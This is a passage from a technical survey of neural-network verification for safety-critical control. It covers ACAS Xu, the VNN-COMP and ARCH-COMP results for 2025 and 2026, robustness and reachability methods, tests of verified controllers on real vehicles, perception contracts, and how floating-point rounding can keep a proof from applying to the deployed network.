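ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for many aircraft computers. The networks compress that table into a few megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Each network is tiny by today's standards, with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. But each neuron can be either on or off, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

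In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University presented Reluplex, a verifier that could handle these networks. Earlier verifiers had managed networks about a tenth of the size. Reluplex is based on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation. It starts by leaving out the connection between each neuron's sum and its output, and finds values that satisfy all the linear conditions. Next, it repairs the neurons whose outputs don't match their sums. It splits a neuron into two cases only if repairs keep failing, so many neurons never need splitting.

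Kaulen and colleagues report that the original run times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each. This gives 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds. In 2026, three tools solved all of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, typically took about two seconds for a proof and a third of a second for a counterexample. Part of the speed-up comes from modern graphics processors.

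The tools proved 139 of the instances and found counterexamples to the other 47, which are not necessarily dangerous defects in ACAS Xu. Judging by the order of the published results, 39 of the violations concern a single property, which requires that "clear of conflict" not have the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Violating it would at most cause an unnecessary turn. Three networks violate the head-on property, but these networks are for aircraft that won't reach the same height for a minute or more, so "clear of conflict" may be good advice. The property doesn't include height, so the fault is probably in the property and not in the networks.

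### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers now run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The 2026 competition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won again. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reported the α,β-CROWN team's fourth win in a row, so the 2026 win was its sixth. Second place in 2026 went to a newcomer, Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and PyRAT was third again.

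The table covers the regular tracks. The organisers counted wrong answers under two rules in 2025, so some entries give a range.

| Tool | Solved, 2025 | Wrong answers, 2025 | Solved, 2026 | Wrong answers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 95% | 0 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Not entered | Not entered | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 78% | 0–2 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 90% | 5–17 | 78% | 94 |
| NNV | 41% | 0–19 | 59% | 0 |
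| CORA | 69% | 2–20 | 53% | 1 |

The percentages are a poor measure of progress between the years because the benchmarks changed. They also overstate the tools' ability, since 1,080 of the 3,373 instances in 2026 came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights each, and both leading tools solved all of those. The winner's results on individual benchmarks in 2026 are more informative.

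| Networks | Weights | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights in a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every instance for VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, although some of the properties to be verified allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but more than a third of their instances remained unsolved. Transformers, the design behind most large AI models, contain operations that are harder to bound tightly than a ReLU.

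The traffic-sign result matters most for cars. No tool proved any instance in either year, but in 2025 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the 45. The verifiers worked well here, since they showed that small changes to the pixels make these networks misread signs.

A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple shows how much branch and bound adds. It first searches for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting the input in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. If that fails, it tries linear relaxation without splitting. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple got no results on several benchmarks, but it suggests that finding violations is often easy and that most of the extra effort goes into proving there are none.

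### Time limits and default settings

Time limits can also distort comparisons between networks. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, a researcher ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 runs (5%) timed out. The six networks had undergone certified training, which adjusts a network so that a verifier can prove more about it. On one task, the verifier proved that a network labelled 66.0% of the test images correctly and robustly, compared with 60.3% for a wider version. But 6.6% of the first network's runs timed out, compared with 14.3% for the wider one. If all the properties left undecided by those timeouts hold, the wider network is more robust, at 74.6% against 72.6%.

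Certified training also reduces accuracy. These two networks labelled 84% and 85% of the unaltered images correctly, but versions trained to withstand changes four times as large labelled only 57% and 58% correctly.

Competitors also tune their tools to the benchmarks, which an ordinary user may not be able to do. König ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, allowing changes of about three brightness levels. Five of the verifiers ran without a graphics processor. On 2,500 properties of ReLU networks that read handwritten digits, at least one of these five solved 1,913, but only 42 were solved by all five. The tools evidently have different strengths, so an engineer whose verifier times out has good reason to try another. Nearly all of them failed on some common network components. When the digit networks included max pooling, which shrinks an image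 by keeping only the highest values, only one of the five verifiers could handle them, and it solved 5 of 400 instances.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claimed proof is much harder, and a bug in the verifier can make a false proof look valid. The organisers usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

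In 2025, one benchmark consisted of 50 instances that each contained a hidden counterexample, but CORA reported proofs for 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12. The table counts wrong answers under two rules, and these false proofs match the difference between the two counts. Under the strict rule, a counterexample had to violate the property when the organisers ran it on their own computer, where rounding can differ slightly. The other rule allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

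The 2026 rules handle borderline cases differently and allow contradictory results. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one instance therefore counted as both proved and violated, and no tool lost points.

The count of wrong answers includes false proofs as well as counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check. Agate, a new entrant, had 955 wrong answers in 2026, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

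Some false proofs could go unnoticed. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than the overall winner. These proofs may all be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The designers of the transformer benchmark had also removed images with known counterexamples, which left few ways to detect a false proof. The organisers hope eventually to require a written proof that a separate program can check.

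### Properties that nobody can write down

A carmaker wants to verify that its network detects every pedestrian. An engineer would have to specify *X*, the set of images that contain a pedestrian, but nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Such a definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network.

Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a photo that a person has already labelled. One 2026 benchmark applies this to a small version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property holds if at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence after any small change to the pixels. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 instances. The proofs cover only those images and slightly changed versions of them, so they don't show that the detector would identify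 a pedestrian in a different photo.

If a verifier proves local robustness for 66% of 10,000 test images, each proof covers every image in a small set around one test image. The 66% is only a statistical estimate of how often such proofs would succeed on other images from the same distribution, and a larger test set would not turn it into a proof about all pedestrians.

The sets also leave out most of the changes that a camera encounters. If a pedestrian in dark clothes moves sideways by one pixel against a white wall, the pixels along the edge may change by 200 levels or more, far more than an ε of 3/255 allows. Raising ε to 200/255 would include the shifted image, but also images of almost anything else, and no network could pass.

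### Brightness, rotation and generated images

Semantic perturbations describe a change in terms of its cause. For brightness, the engineer takes a photo *x₀* and defines

*x(b)* = *x₀* + *b*, for every *b* from −20 to 20

where the same number *b* is added to every pixel. As long as no pixel reaches black or white, this formula is just one more linear layer in front of the network. The verifier then has a single input, *b*, instead of thousands of pixels. It can prove that the label stays the same for all these brightness levels even if the network would fail on arbitrary changes of 20 levels.

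Rotation is harder because pixel values don't change linearly with the angle. A common approach is to divide the range of angles into intervals, calculate the lowest and highest value of each pixel within each interval, and verify the network on each resulting set of images. These sets contain many images that no rotation would produce, so the intervals have to be narrow.

The MetaRoom benchmark shows how narrow a proved property can be. It tests whether classifiers still recognise indoor objects when the camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances and found counterexamples to six. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, and the rotations as small as 0.00025 degrees. At that size, covering one metre of camera travel would take 50,000 proofs for each scene, without counting rotations.

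Other researchers use a second neural network to generate the images. In one benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs, and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 instances and found counterexamples to 12. A similar benchmark for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera was much easier, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

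This comes much closer to a requirement that an engineer would write, such as "the distance error is never more than two metres". However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it leaves out wet asphalt or a partly hidden lorry if the generator never produces them. A counterexample may also be an image that no real camera would record. The problem of defining *X* becomes one of validating the generator, which has a reality gap, as a driving simulator does.

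### Probabilistic guarantees

When a network is too large for a proof about every input in *X*, engineers can settle for a statement about most of them. One method, conformal prediction, needs only the network's outputs, so the network's size affects only the running time. In its simplest form, the engineer draws 999 random images from *X* and records how far each one moves the output from its original value. Another image drawn the same way has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of moving the output further than the largest recorded change.

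The guarantee is weaker than a proof because the sample can easily miss a small region where the network fails. NNV, one of the competing tools, includes a method of this kind for large networks. In 2025 it reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances as proved, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29. At least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong, which matches the upper count of its errors. NNV probably used the probabilistic method on these instances. Random noise would rarely hit the counterexamples, so they matter more to an engineer worried about someone deliberately altering the image than to one worried about noise.

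Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that also covers deliberate changes. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common label. If 300 noisy copies all receive the same label, the zero-failure rule puts that label's true share at 99% or more, with 95% confidence. A mathematical theorem then guarantees that the most common label stays the same for every change smaller than a certain size. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, that size is

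0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58

where 2.33 is the point below which 99% of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a VGG-16 input image, 0.58 allows each value to change by only about 0.4 of a brightness level. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote and not to a single run of the network, so the car has to keep taking the vote while it drives. At ten images a second and 300 copies of each, the car's computer would have to run the network 3,000 times a second.

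## Formal verification of a network inside a control loop

A network can satisfy every property engineers prove about it and still steer a vehicle into a collision, because a collision results from a sequence of outputs and the vehicle's response to them. For example, an ACAS Xu network can satisfy the head-on property by advising a turn too late, or by advising one and cancelling it a second later.

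Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether the 45 networks keep aircraft apart. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, all of which favour the system. They started from every situation in which the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other at the same height and worked backwards, one second at a time, to find which earlier situations could lead there. To make this feasible, they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, which left a finite list of inputs to run.

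The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the same encounters also ended in near collisions without the rounding. In one, the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but they found a near collision at 964 feet per second. Random simulation would probably have missed that one, because in 150 million simulated encounters of the same type, no drone flying faster than 343 feet per second had a near collision.

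### Reachability analysis

Most tools for closed-loop proofs work forwards in time. They calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle can enter from a given set of starting states. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical method, which relies on a digital controller updating its command at fixed intervals and holding it constant in between.

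1. Enclose all the starting states in one set.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give for any state in the set.
3. Use the vehicle's equations of motion to enclose every state that the vehicle can enter during the next control period.
4. Check the result for unsafe states, then return to step 2 with the states at the end of the period.

For most realistic vehicles nobody can calculate the exact reachable set, so the tools calculate a larger set that contains it. If the larger set includes no unsafe state, the vehicle is safe up to the last period. If it does include one, the vehicle may still be safe, because it may never be able to reach that state. Showing that the vehicle violates the property therefore requires an actual run that does so, which the tools usually look for by simulation.

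### How the excess grows

The single-neuron distance-keeper, which brakes at 0.8 × closing speed − 0.1 × gap, is enough to show the problem. Suppose the car ahead holds its speed, the gap is between 19 and 21 metres, the closing speed is between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s, and the control period is 0.1 seconds. Interval bounds put the braking between 1.74 and 2.26 m/s². The new closing speed then lies between

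4.8 − 0.1 × 2.26 ≈ 4.57 and 5.2 − 0.1 × 1.74 ≈ 5.03

so the range has widened from 0.40 to 0.45 m/s. In reality it narrows, because a car that is closing faster also brakes harder. Putting the braking formula into the equation of motion gives

new closing speed = 0.92 × old closing speed + 0.01 × gap

which lies between 4.61 and 4.99. The interval method combined the highest closing speed with the weakest braking, a pair that this controller never produces. It repeats the mistake in every period.

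| Time | Width of the range from intervals | True width |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.45 m/s | 0.39 m/s |
| 1 s | 1.19 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

Splitting the starting set reduces the excess. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) describes the basic procedure, which analyses each piece separately and combines the results. Splitting the starting gap and closing speed into ten parts each gives 100 pieces and shrinks the range after one second from 1.19 to 0.39 m/s. With six variables, the same split would need a million pieces. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) therefore estimates which variables most affect the safety property and splits those.

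A tool can also track how the command depends on the state. Kochdumper and colleagues write both as polynomials in the same underlying variables, so a high closing speed stays linked to hard braking. Their method, now part of the tool CORA, took 2 seconds on one cruise-control problem. Two older tools had published times of 312 and 1,512 seconds on the same problem, though probably on different computers. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes another remedy, which treats several control periods as one larger problem instead of enclosing the states after each period.

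Some of the excess arises because a box around a tilted or curved set includes extra corners, and the next period starts from those corners too. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, calls this the wrapping effect. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured such growth for a rover approaching an obstacle in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They compared the tool NNV, which drew a new box at every step, with their own method, which solves an equation on a fine grid of states. NNV's set of potentially unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. However, each additional variable multiplies the number of points in their grid by 100.

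### A proof about cruise control

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, with a category for neural networks inside control loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's 12 benchmarks and the results of four tools. In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, the network has five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. Its output is an acceleration command *c*, which it updates every 0.1 seconds. Each car's speed *v* and acceleration *a* follow

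rate of change of *a* = −2*a* + 2*c* − 0.0001*v*²

so a car takes about half a second to respond to most of a new command, and air drag slows it slightly. The car ahead brakes with a constant command of −2 m/s².

| Quantity | Range at the start |
|---|---|
| Gap | 79 to 100 m |
| Speed of the car ahead | 32 to 32.2 m/s |
| Own speed | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Acceleration of both cars | 0 |

The property requires the gap to stay at or above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times the car's own speed, which is about 52 metres at the start. CORA took 3.2 seconds to prove this for the 50 control periods.

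The proof covers every combination of starting values in the table and every moment of the next five seconds, which no number of simulations could do. It applies only if the network receives the exact distance and speeds, both cars follow the equation exactly, and the driver ahead brakes in this one way. It therefore doesn't cover worn tyres, a bend, a third car cutting in, or an emergency stop at 6 m/s².

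The property is also fairly easy to satisfy. From the worst starting state, a car that held its speed would still have a gap of about 67 metres after five seconds. To violate the property, the network would have to accelerate the car at roughly 0.9 m/s² for all five seconds. The proof rules out such an error, but it doesn't establish that the network brakes well. If the car ahead kept braking, a car that held its speed would break the rule after about 6.6 seconds, which is beyond the five seconds the proof covers.

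### Results on the other benchmarks

VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. Every second, one of its nine small networks produces new advice. In the benchmark, an aircraft descends towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below it, and the height difference must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach, a tool based on the verifier α,β-CROWN, got the same results.

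| Descent rate | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 ft/s | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 ft/s | Refuted | Refuted |

The refutations at the two highest rates are weak evidence about the networks. At 25.5 feet per second, suppose an aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and pulls up as hard as the model allows. After two seconds it is only 99.5 feet above the intruder, so no advice could have satisfied the property. The aircraft also start 25 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a violation in the first ten seconds is not yet a near collision. The proofs also have a gap, because a real pilot may respond differently from one second to the next.

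The table below compares the tools on several other benchmarks. Times are for proofs.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved | No result |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved | No result |
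| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Not proved | 67 s | 825 s | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | Not proved | No result | Not proved | No result |

As with verifiers for single networks, no tool is best on every benchmark. The immrax times are not fully comparable with the others, because immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously. This assumption can also change the result. On a single-pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved that the controller works when it updates every 0.05 seconds, while immrax found a run in which the continuous version fails.

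In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The standard and robust controllers both have two layers of 64 neurons, but the designers trained the robust one on sets of nearby states instead of single states. This training made the proof about 180 times faster in the verification tool CORA. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and only 25 for the robust one. A manufacturer that wants a proof may therefore gain more by changing how it trains the network than by waiting for a better tool.

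The docking benchmark limits a spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set probably contributes too, since a spacecraft starting at the highest speed and shortest distance is only about 7 millimetres per second below the limit, which leaves almost no room for overapproximation. JuliaReach could prove the property after halving the range of starting velocities.

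Other partial successes also relied on smaller starting sets. CORA is credited with proving the cart-pole benchmark, in which a moving cart balances a pole, but only with each starting range cut to 40% of its length. Because there are four variables, the proof covers less than 3% of the original set.

None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, but verifiers can handle some much larger networks in isolation. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, when NNV took part as a fifth tool (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The four returning tools settled essentially the same problems in both years, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

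### Proofs without a time limit

Five seconds of safety is not enough for a car that drives for hours. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid the time limit by proving that the car never leaves a safe region. Suppose the car ahead holds its speed, and the following car can brake at up to *B*. It can still avoid a collision as long as

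closing speed² / (2*B*) < gap

A car inside the region defined by this condition may always brake fully, and it may choose another acceleration if it will still be inside the region at the end of the control period. The first part of the proof uses a logic for programs that interact with physical motion to show that any controller that follows these rules is safe forever. The second part uses a network verifier to check that the network's command follows the rules for every state in the region. A car that starts in the region is therefore still in it at the end of every control period, however long the trip.

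The rule resembles the Simplex switching rule, except that engineers check every state before the car drives instead of checking the current state while it drives. Standard verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the squared term directly. Teuber and colleagues divide the problem into linear pieces and treat the remaining cases exactly. They proved some VerticalCAS scenarios safe with no time limit and, in others, mapped every region of counterexamples. The method requires exact sensing and a correct model of the vehicle, and someone must first find a suitable safe region.

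### Proved controllers on real vehicles

An early test of such proofs on a physical vehicle used a one-tenth-scale racing car. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer it from lidar distances alone through corridors with right-angled turns. The car ran at a constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The property to be proved was that the car, starting from any point in a 20-centimetre-wide range, would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds.

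The proof needed a model of the lidar as well as the car. Each beam's distance depends on which wall it hits, so if the car's position is uncertain, the proof may have to consider several cases per beam, and the cases multiply. The tool, Verisig, had to split the starting range into pieces 2 to 5 millimetres wide, and a typical piece took more than an hour. Analysing the network took about a tenth of that time. Verisig handled 21 beams for most controllers and nearly finished verifying one controller with 41, while the real lidar has 1,081.

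Ivanov and colleagues then tested 12 of the 21-beam controllers in a real corridor of the same dimensions. Each controller made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with them exposed. Verisig had proved seven of the 12 safe.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

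With the shiny surfaces exposed, one of the proved controllers was safe in none of its ten runs and another in only two of ten. A lidar beam that bounces off a shiny surface may not return, so the car detects open space where there is a wall. The model had no such beams, so the proofs didn't account for them. Covering the surfaces removed most of these faults, but enough remained to cause crashes.

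With the surfaces covered, controllers with a proof were safe in 91% of runs and those without one in 90%, so the counts don't show the strong correlation between proof and safe behaviour that Ivanov and colleagues report. A missing proof doesn't imply a bad controller, because Verisig often ran out of time. With the surfaces exposed, the training algorithm was a much better predictor of safe behaviour. Controllers trained with TD3 were safe in 54 of 60 runs, and those trained with DDPG in 22 of 60.

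The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five beams near the corner, but they couldn't train a network that handled the missing beams. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studied the same car and treated the reflections as adversarial noise, meaning noise that may take its worst possible form.

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reports tests of verified controllers on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor. One of the comparison controllers oscillated slightly on the cart-pole at 50 updates a second and continuously at 100, so a controller can pass a safety check and still perform poorly on hardware.

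In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) check their controllers statistically on simulated runs and then test them on physical machines. Their safe operating regions are about 6 times as large as mathematically certified ones for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. The evidence for these larger regions is only statistical, which is weaker than a mathematical proof, so a rare failure there could go unnoticed.

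### Cameras and bounded errors

Lidar distances in an empty corridor follow from geometry, but no equation gives the camera image of a real street. One way around this is to leave the image out of the proof and assume a limit on the perception network's error:

estimated state = true state + error, with the error inside a stated bound

The verifier then has to show that the vehicle stays safe under any errors within the bound, even if they change at every moment in the most harmful way. Lin and colleagues did this for a simulated rover that navigates by camera in the dark. They assumed that its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it turns on its headlights, and used α,β-CROWN to bound the network's steering. From the result, they derived a rule for when to turn on the headlights that keeps the rover safe without wasting energy. For a simpler controller, they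 also tried 10,000 random error sequences from each starting state, and this missed many unsafe states.

In their other example, a camera-guided aircraft taxiing along a runway, Lin and colleagues based the assumed bound on the errors that a perception network made on simulated images. Using a bound that covered 99.68% of those errors, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds. At ten images a second, there is about a 47% chance of at least one larger error in that time, if errors are independent. One such error probably wouldn't push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof no longer applies once it occurs.

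### Perception contracts

A perception contract lets the bound on perception error vary with the situation. For each true state, within stated conditions, it specifies the set of estimates that the perception network may produce. The engineer proves that the vehicle is safe with any estimate in the set, and separately checks that the real network's estimates fall within it.

For example, the car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry must start its safety stop at least 84 metres away. Suppose the contract allows the network to overestimate the distance by up to 10%. The car must then react when the estimate falls to 92.4 metres. If the contract holds, the true distance is still at least 84 metres then, and the proof doesn't require a description of what a lorry looks like in pixels.

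The check on the network is the weakest step. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that perception is too complex for this check to be a proof, so engineers compare the contract with recorded inputs and outputs. Even if they find no violations, the zero-failure rule gives only an upper bound on how often violations occur, so the proof about the vehicle depends on a statistical premise.

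Contracts can still help engineers find where a system is likely to fail. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies them to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates. The method narrows the contract step by step, using data and the safety requirement, and identifies conditions in which the system may be unsafe, such as a low sun. Engineers can exclude those conditions from the ODD or collect more training images of them.

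The car can also use this information while it drives. An inverse perception contract, as in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), maps the network's output to the set of true states that could have produced it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* chooses the control action for the riskiest states in such a set. If the network estimates the distance to the lorry at 92.4 metres, the car behaves as though it were 84 metres. This protects the car only if the true state is in the set, which again depends on the data.

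### Learned camera models

The alternative is to include an image generator in the proof, as some researchers do when they verify a single network. In a control loop, the generator produces an image from the vehicle's state and a few numbers that represent lighting and surroundings, the driving network turns the image into a command, and the equations of motion give the next state. A verifier can apply reachability analysis to the whole chain. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) addresses a related design in which a learned world model predicts what the vehicle will observe after each action.

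This approach doesn't need a stated error bound, because the perception errors result from running the driving network on the generated images. However, the verifier must do a much larger calculation in every control period, and any excess accumulates as before. Engineers also have to decide how the lighting numbers may change during a run. If the numbers stay fixed, the proof doesn't cover a car that drives from shade into glare. If they can change freely from one image to the next, the verifier has to allow for flickering scenes that no camera would record, which may make a proof impossible.

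The gap between the generator's images and real ones also remains. If the training images contained no shiny walls, the proof would not cover them, just as the racing car's proof did not.

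## Why a proof may not cover the deployed network

A verifier usually proves a property of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The network deployed in a car calculates with rounded numbers, on a chip that the proof doesn't model. If the two networks give different outputs, the proof can be correct and still not apply to the car.

### Four versions of one network

A trained network takes several forms on its way into a vehicle.

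| Form | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical network | The weights and formulas | Nothing, but it assumes exact arithmetic |
| Exported file | The list of operations and the stored weights | The order of the arithmetic inside each operation |
| Compiled code | The instructions and number formats | Sometimes the order in which parallel parts finish |
| Computation on the chip | The actual output | Nothing |

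A typical verifier reads the network from an exported file, often in the ONNX format, and analyses it as a mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX does not prescribe the order of arithmetic operations, so the same file can give different results on different computers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic.

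The forms can also differ for reasons other than rounding. Some exporters record only the operations of one sample run, so the file lacks any branch that run did not take (George, Cruden and colleagues, *TorchLean*, 2026). Mismatched data preparation is another common mistake. If the verified network expects pixel values from 0 to 1 and the car's software supplies values from 0 to 255, the proof covers almost none of the inputs the network will receive. Comparing a few outputs usually exposes mistakes this large, but rounding differences are harder to rule out.

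### Rounding, order and precision

Computers store most fractions only approximately. In double precision, which uses 64 bits per number, the order of two additions can change the result:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The computer rounds after every addition, and the two orders produce different intermediate results to round.

A neuron may add thousands of products. A graphics processor splits this sum among many small processing units and then combines the partial sums. The grouping depends on the chip, the software library and the number of images processed together. *TAO* (2025) also lists scheduling and the merging of operations as causes of variation. A network that in theory always gives the same output for an image can therefore give slightly different outputs for that image on parallel hardware.

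Rounding can also break a mathematical property that a proof relies on. SoftSign, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), never decreases as *x* grows. But Manino and colleagues report that in single precision (32 bits), an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.9374999. For the larger input, the sum in the denominator is rounded up, which makes the result too small.

Lower precision makes the errors larger. For a sum of *n* products, a standard bound holds for every order of addition:

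error ≤ ((1 + *u*)ⁿ − 1) × sum of the products' absolute values

Here *u* is the largest relative error of one operation, about 0.00000006 in single precision and 0.0005 in half precision (16 bits). The formula omits a tiny term for numbers close to zero. With 1,000 products, the factor in front is about 0.006% in single precision and 63% in half precision. The real error is usually far smaller because individual errors tend to cancel, but a proof must cover the worst case.

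Quantisation changes the network's weights, so a proof about the original weights concerns a different function from the one deployed, however accurately the chip does its arithmetic.

### When a small difference changes the decision

Suppose a verifier proves that the score for "stop sign" exceeds every other score by at least *m* for every image in a set. If each computed score lies within δ of its exact value, the computed lead is at least

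*m* − 2δ

so the proof carries over when *m* is greater than 2δ. With *m* = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, the lead stays above 0.0097. If quantisation raises δ to 0.02, another label could come out ahead by 0.03.

The usual robustness property requires only that the correct label have the highest score, by any margin. If numerical error changes each score by at most δ, an engineer can use the verifier to prove a margin of more than 2δ. For a proof about a control loop, the engineer can widen the range of possible commands in every control period by the numerical error. Both methods need an error bound that holds for every input in the set, which is difficult to find.

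Rounding seems to overturn few robustness proofs for ordinary networks in single precision. Murray examined three image classifiers with a certifier that uses exact arithmetic, searching for certified images with a nearby image that the network's actual computation labels differently. Such pairs appeared only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far below the standard test distances of 0.141 to 0.3. A search around the certified test images at the standard distances found no false certificates, though it could have missed some. The certifier also never checks whether the rounding errors are small, and someone who controls the weights can make them large enough to invalidate certificates for ordinary test images.

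Manino and colleagues provide a rough check of whether counterexamples, rather than proofs, carry over to code. They translated networks and properties from VNN-COMP into C, including 208 properties for which verifiers had found counterexamples. At least one counterexample still worked in the C version for 206 of these properties, and none did for the other two.

### Sound for the ideal network or the deployed one

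Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the gap formally. They first add a layer that subtracts each competing score from the correct one, so that the property becomes "no output is negative". Let *f(x)* be the exact output for input *x*, and let *r(x, E)* be the set of all outputs that the deployment environment *E* can produce for *x*. The environment includes the number format, the rounding rules, the hardware and every possible order of operations.

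- **Theoretical soundness:** the verifier reports a proof only if *f(x)* ≥ 0 for every *x* in the set.
- **Practical soundness:** the verifier reports a proof only if *z* ≥ 0 for every *z* in *r(x, E)*, for every *x* in the set that the computer can represent.

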